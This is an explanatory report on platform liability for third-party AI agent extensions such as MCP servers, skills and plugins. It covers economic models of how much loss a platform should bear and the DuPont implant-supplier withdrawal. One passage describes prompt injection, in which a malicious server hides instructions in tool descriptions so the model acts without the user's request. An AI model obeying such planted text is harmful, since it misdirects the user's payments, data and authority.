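# Liability for third-party add-ons and the openness of AI platforms

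## What an open AI platform is, and what liability for an add-on means

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to take actions in other computer systems on its user's behalf. Many agents and assistants run extensions, which are add-ons written by people outside the company that makes the product. Extensions can let an assistant search a calendar, query a database or pay a bill. A product that runs or sells other people's extensions is a platform, like a phone with an app store. Platforms differ in openness, which is how freely outsiders may build, distribute and install extensions and how much those extensions may do.

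Downstream liability is a platform's legal duty to pay for harm caused through an extension it did not make. This duty gives the platform a reason to check extensions before admitting them or to charge their makers for the risk, but also a reason to admit fewer extensions or none. Suppliers of implant materials, makers of modular machines, websites and app stores have all faced some version of this choice, and their record is much longer than that of AI agents.

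### How an agent uses an extension

Suppose a two-person firm writes an extension that pays bills, and a user installs it in a large company's assistant. The extension will probably communicate with the assistant through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic, the maker of the assistant Claude, created for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. In July 2026, developers were downloading the standard's main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2026).

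The firm's half of the connection is an MCP server, a program that offers one or more tools. Each tool is a single operation, such as looking up an invoice or sending a payment. The server may run on the user's computer or on the firm's own machines. The assistant's half is the client. Under the message sequence in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), paying an electricity bill would go like this:

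1. The client asks the server what tools it has. For each tool the server sends back a name, a description in plain language and a schema, which lists the inputs the tool needs (here a payee, an amount and a due date).
2. The user types a request to pay the electricity bill. The model reads the request together with the tool descriptions and picks the payment tool.
3. The client sends the server a call containing the tool's name and the inputs, which the model has filled in.
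4. The server carries out the operation and returns a result. The client passes the result to the model, which acts on it, perhaps by reporting the payment to the user and perhaps by calling another tool.

The user does not need to mention the extension. ChatGPT also uses installed plugins automatically when they are relevant to a request, according to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*.

A call that accesses someone's account usually has to carry that person's permissions. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the user approves a set of scopes, such as reading files without changing them. An authorisation server then issues an access token, a string of characters that the client attaches to every request as proof of the approval. The client should ask only for the scopes the job needs. Authorisation is optional in MCP, though, and a server on the user's own computer takes its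 credentials from that computer instead. The extension acts with the user's authority when it uses these credentials, so the outside service can't easily tell whether the user wanted a particular payment.

The arrangement relies heavily on text written by the extension's maker. A malicious server can hide instructions in that text to make the model do something the user never asked for. Anthropic's *Get started with custom connectors using remote MCP* warns users about this attack, known as prompt injection. It also warns that a server's developer may change how a tool behaves after the user has connected it. MCP's maintainers recommend in Model Context Protocol that a person always be able to refuse a call, but they use the word "should" rather than "must". Users of Claude can click "Allow always" for a tool, and Claude's Research feature calls tools without further approval. A mistaken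 payment could therefore start in the firm's code, the wording of a description, the model's choice of tool or inputs, the way the platform asked for confirmation, or with a user who clicked without reading.

### Servers, skills, plugins and directories

A skill gives an agent instructions for a task, whereas an MCP server gives it actions it can take. In the Agent Skills format, a skill is a folder containing a file of written instructions and, optionally, scripts and reference documents. The agent at first loads only each skill's name and description. When a task matches, it reads the full instructions, follows them, and runs any bundled code it needs. A bill-paying skill might contain only written instructions, telling the agent to compare each invoice with the supplier's last one, but badly written instructions could still lead the agent to pay the wrong person. Anthropic's *Equipping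 agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced skills in October 2025, and the company made the format an open standard that December.

A plugin packages several such parts so that a user can install them together. In ChatGPT, it may combine skills with connections to outside services. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, it may also contain hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments, such as after every file edit. Such a plugin can run code with the user's privileges, as Anthropic tells users, whether it came from Anthropic's official marketplace or someone else's.

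Until recently, a firm that wanted to reach several assistants had to repackage its plugin for each. In 2026, maintainers from Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel published a common package format, Agent Plugins 1.0.0, and Google joined them in August. Hou, Wang and Blount (2026), in *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more*, acknowledge that the format has no install mechanism, no permission model, no requirement to isolate plugin code from the rest of the machine, and no check on where a plugin came from. Kirschner (2026), in *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins*, explains that these decisions stay with each platform. An outside developer can now build a plugin once for many assistants, but each assistant's owner still decides which plugins to admit and what they may access, and downstream liability would bear on those decisions.

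Users find extensions through directories, also called marketplaces or registries, whose operators do very different amounts of vetting and moderation. Anthropic reviews the servers in its own directory, which held more than 950 in July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The open MCP Registry holds descriptions of servers and pointers to their code. Its maintainers check that a publisher controls the name it publishes under but leave code scanning to others, according to Model Context Protocol. Under the Model Context Protocol moderation policy, they remove malware and spam but not servers with security vulnerabilities, because they believe in "keeping the registry open" and expect the marketplaces that draw on it to moderate.

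### Four questions about openness

Before this debate turned to AI agents, *Open Robotics* (Calo 2011) classed home robots as "open" or "closed" according to whether they had a fixed function, ran third-party software and accepted new parts. For agent platforms, it helps to ask who may build, distribute and install extensions, and what an extension may do once installed.

Nearly anyone may build add-ons because the formats are public, but there are restrictions inside organisations. According to OpenAI, members of ChatGPT Enterprise workspaces may use plugins by default, but an administrator must turn on a separate permission before they can create plugins that use MCP servers.

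Distribution is more restricted. Makers must verify their identity, then pass automated checks and a review, to be listed in OpenAI's public directory, according to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*. Users can link Claude to MCP servers, which Anthropic calls connectors. Once a connector has passed review and entered the directory, Claude may recommend it during a conversation. Makers can share the web address of an unreviewed "custom" connector, but Anthropic tells developers that Claude will never suggest it.

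People on individual plans can add a custom connector to Claude themselves, though free users may have only one. On a Team plan, only the organisation's owners can add it, and each member then connects separately. So a platform can be open about who builds add-ons while restricting who installs them. The two-person firm may build its connector without asking anyone, but an employee at a company with a Team plan cannot add it without an owner's help.

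An extension's permissions can depend on the user's ChatGPT plan. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, business and education customers get full support, including actions that create or change things, while subscribers on the individual Pro plan are limited to reading and fetching. The bill-paying extension could show a Pro subscriber an unpaid invoice but not pay it.

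A platform that wants less exposure to lawsuits can become less open in several ways. It could remove a bill-paying extension from its directory, limit it to business customers, or allow it only to read invoices. Anyone who measured openness by counting the extensions in the directory would miss the last two changes.

### When the extension does harm

The bill-paying extension could go wrong in at least three ways. It could pay a forged $5,000 invoice that a fraudster emailed to the user in a real supplier's name. It could erase the only copy of a family's photographs while clearing out old scanned bills. If the user has installed it on a home robot, it could send the robot to the front door to collect paper bills, and the robot could knock a visitor down the steps. The harms are lost money, lost data and a bodily injury, and the injured visitor never accepted anyone's terms of service.

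Under negligence law, a defendant must pay only if they failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the harm. Judge Learned Hand set out a much-cited American test of carelessness in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Leaving out a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose one user in 2,000 pays a forged $5,000 invoice. The expected loss is $2.50 per user, so if a ten-cent check of the supplier's bank details would have prevented it, somebody should have made the check.

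Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for harm caused by a defective product no matter how careful the defendant was, but the claimant still has to prove a defect. A product has a manufacturing defect when one unit departs from its design, a design defect when the design is unreasonably dangerous, and a warning defect when the maker left out instructions or warnings that would have made it reasonably safe. An extension that never compares a payee's account number with the one on earlier invoices might have a design defect. American courts have not agreed on whether such software is a "product".

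Under either rule, the claimant must prove causation, meaning that the harm would not have happened without the defect or carelessness and that the link between that failing and the harm is close enough for the law to count it. This may be hard to prove when an agent is involved. Bouzoukas (2026) wrote *If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties* after a malware-scanning service had detected hundreds of malicious extensions in one public marketplace. The paper describes a hypothetical finance team whose invoice automation has forwarded a confidential attachment to an outsider. Nobody on the team can find a clear record of which extension ran, what it opened or what it sent.

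More than one defendant may be liable for the same loss, and the rule for dividing liability matters a great deal when one of them can't pay. Suppose a court assigns 90 per cent of the blame for the forged $5,000 payment to the two-person firm, which has no money, and 10 per cent to the platform. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the user collects $500 from the platform and loses the other $4,500. Under joint and several liability, the user may collect all $5,000 from the platform, which can then claim the firm's share from the firm but won't recover it.

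A platform's terms might require the firm that makes an add-on to repay whatever the platform has to pay out because of the add-on. This contractual promise to cover another party's legal losses is called an indemnity. It does not stop the user from suing the platform, and the platform can recover only as much as the firm's assets or insurance will cover.

Legislators can also bar claims against the platform. An immunity does so regardless of how much care the platform took, so the platform keeps its protection even if it never looks at an extension. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act gives websites an immunity for much of what their users post, and Calo proposed a selective one that would protect makers of open robots from suits over what consumers do with them. A safe harbour protects the platform only while it meets stated conditions, so the platform has to keep doing whatever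 work they require. American copyright law has one for websites that host infringing files, and a site that ignores a valid takedown notice can lose it.

The kind of loss can decide a case before anyone reaches these questions. American courts often refuse damages for purely financial loss in tort, the law of civil wrongs outside contract, and leave the claimant to whatever the contract provides. Calo writes that such doctrines quickly headed off the prospect of liability for software in general, but that suits over physical harm from computers and software can succeed. So the visitor has the best chance against the platform, and the user who paid the forged invoice has the worst. The claim over the photographs falls in between, because the law in many places is unsettled on whether a file counts as property that someone can damage.

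### The chilling argument

Calo worried that the prospect of crippling liability would lead entrepreneurs and investors to abandon open robots for machines with narrower functions. He was writing before any test case, and he thought the uncertainty alone might drive capital away. Applied to AI platforms, his argument has four premises.

1. Extension makers often cannot pay, so victims sue the platform. The two-person firm, with $200,000 in the bank, is judgment-proof against any larger award, and so is a maker whom no court can reach. The part of the loss that the maker does not pay is the residual liability, which the law may put on the platform. Evidence against this premise would be makers who carry enough capital or insurance to meet typical claims, or court records in which victims recover from makers and leave the platform alone.

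2. The expected cost can exceed what the platform earns from openness. Suppose a million people install the extension, one in 2,000 of them pays a forged $5,000 invoice in the course of a year, and all of them claim successfully. The losses come to $2.5 million. The firm pays $200,000 and the platform $2.3 million. If the platform earns $2 a year from each installation, it ends the year $300,000 worse off than if it had kept the extension out. These figures are invented, and real ones could undo the premise: few successful claims, cheap liability insurance, or large earnings from openness, including the fees of subscribers who stay for the extensions.

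3. The platform cannot cheaply tell safe extensions from harmful ones or charge for the risk. If it could, the sum above would come out differently. Another 50 cents per installation would turn the $300,000 loss into a $200,000 gain. A screening programme that cost $300,000 and stopped half the forged payments would leave the platform $650,000 ahead with no change in price. A measured fall in harm after inexpensive review would count against the premise, as would platforms that make risky extensions pay their way through fees, deposits or compulsory insurance.

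4. Closing is therefore the platform's cheapest response. Platforms that came under liability and stayed as open as before would be evidence against this. So, in another way, would platforms that closed with no liability in prospect, because they would suggest that something else drives the decision, such as a wish to keep the sales for themselves. A platform that capped payments at $200 and went on admitting every maker would be harder to classify, since it would have closed on what an extension may do and stayed open on who may build, distribute and install one.

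## Add-on makers who cannot pay: how much of the loss the platform should carry

The chilling argument starts from makers who cannot pay, but such makers also have less reason to be careful. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a flaw in the two-person firm's extension will cost its users $2.5 million, and that a $50,000 security review would find and fix the flaw. The review saves an expected $250,000, so somebody should buy it. But the firm has only $200,000 to lose, so the review saves the firm an expected $20,000, less than the review's price, and the firm will probably do without it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Steven Shavell's 1986 analysis found that injurers with few assets take too little care and engage in risky activities too often.

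When an add-on maker cannot pay for the harm it causes, victims look for someone who can. Patients did this when the implant maker Vitek went bankrupt, as did a burned customer when an overseas seller on Amazon never came to court. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2025) uses a mathematical model to work out how much of the loss the platform should bear in such cases.

### The model

There are two kinds of maker, safe and harmful. A harmful maker need not be a crook. It could be a firm that saved money by never comparing a payee's bank details with those on earlier invoices. It gains more than a safe maker from each interaction with a user, but its interactions go wrong more often. Events run in this order:

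1. The platform sets a price that makers pay per interaction. It also commits to a screening effort, which is the share of harmful makers it will catch. Everyone can see both.
2. Makers, who know which kind they are, decide whether to join. Users join free.
3. The platform screens the makers and blocks the harmful ones it catches.
4. The remaining makers interact with users, and some users suffer a loss.
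5. Those users sue. The maker pays them damages of ws and the platform pays wp, and the two sums together never exceed the loss.

Users in the basic model cannot refuse a particular interaction, much as members of a social network cannot choose which advertisements they see. Users of an assistant that calls installed extensions on its own are in a fairly similar position, although they chose to install the extensions.

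The invented figures below are enough to work the model through.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| d | loss when an interaction goes wrong | $100 |
| θb, θg | chance of that loss with a harmful maker, a safe maker | 0.20, 0.02 |
| αb, αg | what a harmful maker, a safe maker gains per interaction before fees and damages | $12, $10 |

An interaction with a harmful maker brings a gain of $12 and an expected loss of $20, which leaves society $8 worse off. Society is $8 better off from an interaction with a safe maker, which brings $10 and costs $2. Ideally, all the safe makers would join the platform and the harmful ones would stay away.

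### Makers who can pay

If makers pay for the whole loss, a harmful maker expects to pay $20 in damages for every $12 it gains, so it won't join at any price. The safe maker expects to pay $2 and is willing to join, so making the platform liable as well would add nothing.

Makers can fall a long way short of full payment before this changes. The most a maker will pay the platform is its gain minus its expected damages, or α − θ × ws. The two kinds of maker will pay the same amount when the maker's damages equal

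ŵ = (αb − αg)/(θb − θg) = (12 − 10)/(0.20 − 0.02) ≈ $11.10.

Above that threshold, safe makers can afford a higher price than harmful ones, because a harmful maker is ten times as likely to pay damages. The platform can then set a price that only safe makers can afford, without inspecting anyone.

The platform may not want to price out harmful makers, though. Suppose one maker in five is harmful and makers can pay $15 of each loss. If the platform charges $9.70, only the safe makers join, and it collects an average of $7.76 for every maker in the market. If it charges $9, they all join and it collects $9 for each. A platform with no liability therefore charges $9 and lets the harmful makers in. If it must pay at least $31 of each loss, charging $9.70 becomes more profitable. Once makers can pay about $21.70 of each loss, the platform prices out the harmful ones even if it has no liability.

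So in this example, platform liability becomes unnecessary once makers can cover a certain share of the loss, and that share is less than a quarter. Compulsory insurance for makers therefore looks attractive, but riskier makers would have to pay higher premiums. A flat premium would cost safe and harmful makers the same, so the harmful ones could again outbid the safe ones.

### Makers who cannot pay

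Now suppose makers have nothing, so ws = 0. Safe makers will pay the platform up to $10 and harmful ones up to $12. Any price high enough to drive out the harmful makers would also drive out the safe ones. The platform charges $10 and both kinds join.

This is a problem for one reply to the chilling argument, which is that a platform can add the cost of the risk to its fee. A uniform fee raises money to pay victims. But if careless makers earn more per installation than careful ones, the careful ones leave first when the fee goes up, so the platform also has to screen.

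Whether it does so depends on what it earns from a harmful maker that it leaves in place, which is $10 minus 0.20 × wp. With no liability, that is a profit of $10. The platform would not screen even if screening were free. Its incentive matches society's when it loses exactly what society loses, which is $8, and that happens when wp is $90. For makers whose payments are at or below the threshold ŵ, Hua and Spier give the best platform liability as

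wp* = d − ws − (1 − θg/θb)(ŵ − ws),

which here is 100 − 0 − 0.9 × 11.1 = $90.

The platform should pay less than the full $100, even when nobody else is paying anything, because paying the full amount would lead it to spend too much on screening. Of the $12 gain from a harmful maker, the platform collects $10 through its price and the maker keeps $2. The maker's $2 counts as a gain to society, but the platform gets none of it. If the platform bears the whole $20 of expected harm, it therefore loses $10 on each harmful maker, while society loses $8.

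The size of this mistake depends on what screening costs. Suppose again that one maker in five is harmful, and that screening gets steadily more expensive as the platform tries to catch more of them. (The table uses a marginal cost of 1.6e/(1 − e) dollars per maker, where e is the share caught. This is an invented formula that fits the paper's conditions.)

| Platform pays per loss (wp) | Platform's gain on each harmful maker left in place | Society's gain | Share of harmful makers caught |
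|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | +$10 | −$8 | 0% |
| $50 | $0 | −$8 | 0% |
| $60 | −$2 | −$8 | 20% |
| $90 | −$8 | −$8 | 50% |
| $100 | −$10 | −$8 | 56% |

In this example, raising the platform's liability from zero to $90 makes society about 49 cents better off per maker, and raising it further to $100 loses only about one cent of that gain. A court would therefore do little damage by charging the platform for the whole loss. If it cautiously charged the platform $50, it would achieve nothing.

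A platform can also keep harmful makers out more cheaply by charging for applications. Hua and Spier consider a fee that the platform keeps even when it rejects the applicant. Suppose the fee is $10 and there is no further charge. A harmful maker then pays $10 to apply and gains $12 only if it slips through, so it stays away once its chance of being caught is more than one in six. The platform can screen much less than in the table and still have no harmful makers to catch. Yet a platform with no liability would not charge such a fee, since it would be turning away paying customers. Premise 3 of the chilling argument, that platforms cannot cheaply sort good extensions from bad, may therefore be based partly on platforms that have never had a reason to try.

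### When liability closes the platform

Under Hua and Spier's assumptions, nothing could make the platform shut. They assume that a little screening costs almost nothing, and that interactions would be worthwhile on average even if society's gain from each were only $10. With these figures, the second assumption means that fewer than 44.4 per cent of makers are harmful.

Dropping both assumptions produces a closure. Let 45 per cent of makers be harmful and let screening be impossible. The average chance of a loss is then 0.101, and the platform's profit per interaction is

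10 − 0.101 × wp.

The platform loses 10 cents on each interaction and shuts down at wp = $100, but earns 91 cents and stays open at $90. Staying open is better for society, because the interactions are worth 80 cents each on average (0.55 × $8 − 0.45 × $8). The last $10 of liability made little difference in the table, but here it eliminates the whole market.

This example illustrates the chilling argument, but full liability causes a wasteful closure only when between 44.4 and 50 per cent of makers are harmful. Below that range, the platform stays open even when it pays for all the losses and cannot screen makers. Above it, the interactions do more harm than good and the platform ought to close.

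The band is narrow because the platform in this model collects the safe maker's entire $10 gain. A real platform might collect much less, say $1.50 per interaction, if it charges makers little and most of the benefit goes to them and their users. At wp = $90, even a safe maker would cost that platform $1.80 in expected damages. It would therefore shut out every maker, including those whose interactions are worth $8 each to society, even if it could screen perfectly. The chilling argument thus depends heavily on premise 2, which compares the platform's liability with its earnings from openness. Those earnings are hard for outsiders to estimate when a company gives extensions away to attract subscribers.

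### Consent, mistakes and rivals

On a shopping site, buyers can refuse a product that looks dangerous. Hua and Spier adapt the model to this case by letting users consider some share of the possible loss before they buy. The more of the loss users consider, the less they will pay when some makers are harmful, and the less the platform can charge. The platform therefore has a reason to screen makers even without liability. If users consider half the loss, the best platform liability in the worked example falls from $90 to $80. If they consider four fifths, it falls to $50, and at nine tenths or more it is zero.

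Those figures assume that users can see how thoroughly the platform screens add-ons. If they can't, extra screening earns the platform no extra trust and so no extra revenue. With the screening costs used in the table, the best liability is then $87.50, even when users fully understand the risks and bear all of them. Users of an agent platform are probably closer to this second case, since they may know that a company reviews the extensions in its directory but have little way of telling how thoroughly.

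Consent also covers only the person who gives it. Someone who installs a bill-paying extension can weigh the risk to their own money, but a visitor whom a home robot knocks down the steps never agreed to the risk. For losses like the visitor's, the best platform liability is again $90.

Screening can also block safe makers by mistake, which is the loss that advocates of openness worry about most. Hua and Spier find that such mistakes make the best platform liability slightly higher. If a safe maker is a tenth as likely to be blocked as a harmful one, the best share of harmful makers to catch drops from 50 per cent to 37.5 per cent, because each safe maker blocked costs society $8. The best liability still rises, from $90 to about $90.40, because the platform loses $8.20 when it blocks a safe maker, slightly more than society does, and so already has enough reason to avoid these mistakes.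 This result again depends on the platform collecting the safe maker's whole gain. A platform that collected $1.50 would have little reason to avoid blocking safe makers. In the paper's own example with users who differ in how much they value a product, the platform can screen too much because it ignores the benefit to its keenest users.

When add-on makers can pay little or nothing, the cost of lawsuits raises the best level of platform liability, partly because victims may not sue if they have to pay to do so. But if legal costs exceed the benefit of better screening, less liability, or none, may be better.

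Competition usually reduces the need for platform liability, because a platform that visibly screens more attracts users from its rival. In the paper's version with two platforms, each user picks one, while makers can join both. If the platforms are different enough for each to keep some loyal users, the best level of liability is above zero but lower than for a monopoly. If they are nearly interchangeable, they screen too much even without liability, because each keeps trying to look safer than the other until their profits are gone. Some liability then helps by using up money they would have spent on excess screening.

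### Models in which liability backfires

In the main model, a maker is either safe or harmful, and the platform pays damages in addition to what the maker pays. Changing either assumption can reverse the result.

Yasui (2022), in a Japanese-language talk on platforms' liability for defective products, treats safety as something makers choose to spend money on. Buyers can't see that spending, so they rely on a maker's reputation on the platform. They will pay only a low price for a product they have doubts about, which gives makers a reason to invest in safety. If the platform promises compensation, they may buy the doubtful product anyway. Makers can then cut their spending without losing sales, and products become less safe, if the platform can't screen out such products beforehand.

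The crucial assumption is that buyers reward the safer maker. In Hua and Spier's shopping version, by contrast, buyers know only the average risk across the whole platform, so a careful maker cannot charge more than a careless one. Agent extensions could fit either case. Reviews and ratings might help users choose which ones to install. But an agent may then pick a tool without the user noticing, and a mistake can hardly damage a maker's reputation if nobody traces it to that maker. The finance team in Bouzoukas's example could not even establish which extension had run.

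Zennyo (2026), in *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?*, also lets sellers choose how much to invest in safety, but divides a single liability between them and the platform. If the platform is free to choose, it takes no share, because taking one would weaken the sellers' incentive to make safe goods. A law that forces it to take a share can leave consumers better or worse off. Such a law is more likely to help when the platform has weak market power or faces competition, and less likely to help when the sellers are judgment-proof. Hua and Spier, by contrast, find platform liability most useful when sellers are judgment-proof.

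The two papers are closer than this suggests. When Zennyo lets the platform invest in screening out judgment-proof sellers, liability encourages that investment and brings larger gains. The effect of liability therefore depends heavily on whether the platform can do anything about bad sellers besides pay for the harm they cause. Manna, De Chiara and colleagues, in *Platform Liability and Reputational Sanctions*, likewise find that platform liability can either raise or lower investment in safety when consumers can also punish a bad product through reputation.

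Jeon, Lefouili and Madio (2026), in *Platform Liability and Innovation*, study a different harm, the infringement of intellectual property. The sellers in their model are innovators, who create new products, and imitators, some of whom infringe the innovators' rights. Buyers can tell the two apart, and they benefit from imitations because competition gives them a better deal. The platform avoids liability only if it screens to a required standard and delists every infringer it identifies.

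With stricter screening, innovators face fewer copies, so they earn more from each buyer. But buyers get less from each type of product, so fewer of them may join the platform. Suppose that stricter screening raises an innovator's profit per buyer by 10 per cent and cuts the buyer's benefit per product by 5 per cent. Innovation falls if the number of buyers shrinks by more than 2 per cent for each 1 per cent drop in the platform's value to them. Otherwise it rises. Jeon and colleagues show that when innovation falls, everyone loses, including the innovators the rule was meant to protect.

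This result holds only if buyers like the infringing product and it does them no harm, as with a cheap copy of a popular calendar extension. It doesn't hold for an extension that pays forged invoices, because removing that extension makes the platform more attractive to users. The paper is therefore a reason for caution about making platforms liable for copying, but is much less relevant to liability for stolen money or injuries.

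A platform can also respond by changing its business. *The economics of platform liability* (Lefouili and Madio, 2022), a survey of this research, describes several ways a marketplace might do this. It could raise sellers' fees to cover the cost of screening, which would lead some sellers to leave, and then some buyers. It could ask buyers to waive their right to sue, where the law allows that, but the waiver would not cover people who never used the platform. Or it could sell more products of its own, which it can inspect directly. Under a very harsh form of strict liability, small platforms might disappear and some others might move further towards selling their own goods.

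The equivalent for an AI company would be to replace outside extensions with its own tools. That would be a closure in the sense of premise 4, even if users noticed no loss of features. Lefouili and Madio analyze platforms' incentives to do this, but they do not measure how many have done it. A platform that charges both sides might also partly offset higher fees by giving buyers a discount, which would keep buyers on the platform and so give sellers a reason to stay.

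### Strict liability or negligence

The platform in the worked example is under strict liability. Under negligence, if a court required it to catch half of the harmful makers, it would do so and then owe nothing. It would screen as much as under strict liability of $90, but victims would bear the remaining losses. The platform would earn about $8.70 per maker instead of $5.45.

Hua and Spier (2023), in *Platform Liability Rules*, compare the two rules in a separate model where the platform also earns money from advertising or data. Both rules lead the platform to take the right precautions, but they result in different numbers of users. The difference depends on whether users pay for the platform and on who gets hurt.

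| | Users pay a price | Users pay nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Users are the victims | same number join under either rule | more join under strict liability |
| Bystanders are the victims | more join under negligence | same number join under either rule |

When paying users are the victims, strict liability raises the price by the damages they can expect to receive, so they are no better or worse off. When the service is free, the price doesn't rise to offset those damages, so the expected compensation leads more people to join. When bystanders are the victims and users pay, strict liability adds the bystanders' losses to the price. Under negligence, the price leaves those losses out, so more people join and the bystanders bear the harm that remains. Many AI assistants have both free and paid versions, so the same rule could affect the two groups of users differently.

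Negligence is harder to apply in practice than in the model. A court has to decide how much screening was reasonable, and the victim has to prove that the platform did less. Lefouili and Madio point out that neither problem arises under strict liability. An outsider may find it very hard to show what a company's review of an extension involved, let alone what it should have involved.

Even under strict liability, the victim must prove what caused the loss. In simulations of their copying model, Jeon and colleagues find that negligence does better than strict liability when innovators can seldom prove that an infringing copy harmed them. If almost nobody can prove a claim, strict liability hardly differs from no liability, whereas a screening standard still makes the platform screen. Strict liability does better when claims are easier to prove, and when buyers lose a lot from the removal of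 copies.

The rules differ most in when they lead a platform to close. Under strict liability of $100, the earlier platform that cannot screen and has 45 per cent harmful makers closes. Under negligence, it has neglected no available precaution, so it pays nothing, keeps its $10 per interaction and stays open, which is better for society. But it would also stay open with 60 per cent harmful makers, when each interaction leaves society $1.60 worse off on average, unless a court found that opening the platform to outsiders was itself careless.

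## Withdrawal: what plastics suppliers did when they feared implant lawsuits

In the early 1990s, several of America's largest chemical companies stopped selling plastics and silicone to makers of permanent medical implants. Patients had sued DuPont over jaw implants that contained its Teflon but that another company had designed and sold. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) used the episode to measure how a supplier's liability affects the companies that depend on it. In the chilling argument, the chemical companies correspond to a platform and the implant makers to extension makers.

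### Vitek's jaw implants

Charles Homsy, a chemical engineer, left DuPont in 1966 after failing to interest it in medical uses for Teflon. The next year, he ordered 60 pounds of the resin for his research at a Houston hospital. According to the Oregon Court of Appeals in *Hoyt v. Vitek, Inc.* (1995), DuPont replied that it did not make Teflon for medical use, pointed to studies of severe reactions to synthetic implants, and said it would sell only if the buyer took full responsibility for the consequences. Homsy accepted the terms. He founded Vitek in 1969, and in 1983 the company began selling a jaw implant that contained Teflon.

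Surgeons liked the implant at first, but in many patients it slowly broke up, and the body's reaction to the Teflon particles wore away the surrounding bone. In January 1990 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told Vitek to warn surgeons against implanting any more. Vitek filed for bankruptcy that June.

Vitek could no longer pay damages, but DuPont could. A total of 1,605 patients and spouses brought 651 suits across more than 40 states. In a 2019 manuscript of their study, Galasso and Luo traced 485 separate cases against DuPont and found that 44 per cent did not name Vitek. DuPont had turned down a partnership with Vitek in 1986, partly because its technical staff thought the implants might suit a small firm but create too much liability for a "deeper pocket" company.

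### What it cost DuPont to win

DuPont won nearly all the cases. The Oregon judges released it because Teflon was safe for many uses and DuPont had no control over Vitek's decision to put it in a jaw. Several other courts also ruled for the company. Galasso and Luo write that DuPont eventually won every suit that went to trial, though it lost at least once along the way. According to The Gray Sheet's *DuPont*, a trade news item from the time, an Oregon trial court awarded $468,000 to a patient, Judy Hoyt. DuPont planned to appeal and said courts had dismissed 71 other cases.

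DuPont's defence took ten years and cost more than $40 million, or about $61,000 per suit. The company had earned a few thousand dollars from the Teflon in the implants, about five cents per device. The House Judiciary Committee's *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998* (1998), a report on the bill that Congress later passed, puts the sales at less than $100 and the legal costs at "several million dollars". By either account, DuPont's legal costs were thousands of times its sales of Teflon for the implants.

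This fits premise 2 of the chilling argument, that liability can cost more than openness earns. DuPont's costs came almost entirely from defending itself, so being sued was enough to make the business unprofitable. Suppliers may also have feared losing in court. If every suit had ended in an award like Hoyt's, DuPont would have owed about $305 million, and even a small chance of that would worry a company earning five cents per device.

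### How the suppliers withdrew

On January 15, 1993, DuPont wrote to its customers that it would stop selling materials for permanent implants by the end of January 1994, blaming the "unpredictable and excessive costs" of doing business with implant makers. It would supply makers of temporary implants only under a contract that acknowledged the use and included measures to manage the risk. Its policy for other medical devices did not change. Galasso and Luo reprint the letter in the online appendix to their published article.

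In 1992, after problems with silicone breast implants had led to a second wave of suits, Dow Chemical and Dow Corning also stopped supplying makers of permanent implants. In a survey for the implant makers' trade association, about 60 per cent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, and gave fear of lawsuits as their main reason. Many of the others demanded strong indemnities and proof that the buyer had enough insurance or other assets to honour them. The association was lobbying for a change in the law, so its survey may overstate the problem, but the withdrawals of DuPont and Dow are on record.

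The withdrawal affected makers of heart valves and pacemakers, whose products had nothing to do with Vitek's. Suppliers found it hard to charge implant makers more instead of withdrawing, because implant makers could get the same plastics from wholesalers or the suppliers' other customers. DuPont's sales figures imply that a surcharge of several hundred dollars on each jaw implant would have covered its legal costs, if anyone had known those costs in advance.

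The model in Galasso and Luo's manuscript shows how expected legal costs can raise prices and reduce sales before a supplier leaves the market. Suppose implant makers' demand for plastic falls steadily as the price rises, reaching zero at $1 a unit. With no liability, the supplier charges 50 cents. If each unit sold for implants also brings an expected legal cost of l dollars, the supplier's most profitable price for those units is (1 + l)/2 dollars. At l = 0.50, the price is 75 cents and implant makers buy half as much as they would without liability. The supplier leaves the implant market only when l exceeds $1, the most any implant maker would pay.

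Now suppose that the supplier must charge all its customers the same price and that implants are 1 per cent of its market. Raising the price to cover the legal risk would lose sales in the other 99 per cent, so the supplier does better to abandon implants once l passes about 50 cents. A supplier that can't charge separately for a risk will therefore withdraw at about half the expected cost.

### The fall in implant patents

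Galasso and Luo compared 46,645 US medical device patents filed between 1985 and 1995 to find out whether the withdrawal reduced innovation. They wrote a program that searched patent texts for the names of implanted devices alongside words such as "implantable" and "prosthesis". The US patent office sorts inventions into narrow subclasses, and Galasso and Luo classed a subclass as implants if at least 80 per cent of its patents were for implants. They left out jaw and breast implants because patients' fears and lawsuits against the makers could also have reduced innovation in those devices.

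They then used a difference-in-differences method to compare the change in patenting for implants with the change for other devices. Before 1990, implant subclasses averaged 0.52 fewer patents a year than other device subclasses. From 1990 on, the other subclasses averaged 2.06 patents a year. If the gap had stayed the same, implant subclasses would have averaged 1.54, but the actual figure was 0.56 lower, a fall of 36 per cent relative to other devices.

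The 36 per cent figure comes from the 2019 manuscript, and the checks in the published appendix give similar results. Those that use the same definition of an implant subclass show a drop of 0.55 to 0.61 patents a year. The percentage is less certain than the drop in patents, because it assumes that implant subclasses would otherwise have gained as many patents as the others despite starting from a lower level. Two other models in the appendix, which estimate the proportional change directly, imply falls of about 14 and 27 per cent, and the smaller estimate is only weakly significant.

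Two findings suggest that the suppliers' withdrawal caused the fall in implant patenting, rather than something else, such as a general loss of faith in implants. Patenting fell more among American firms than among foreign ones, by about 0.34 patents per subclass a year. Foreign firms selling in the United States faced the same patients and product liability law as American firms, but they could more easily buy plastics from foreign suppliers. Hospital records also showed no significant drop in implant operations compared with other procedures.

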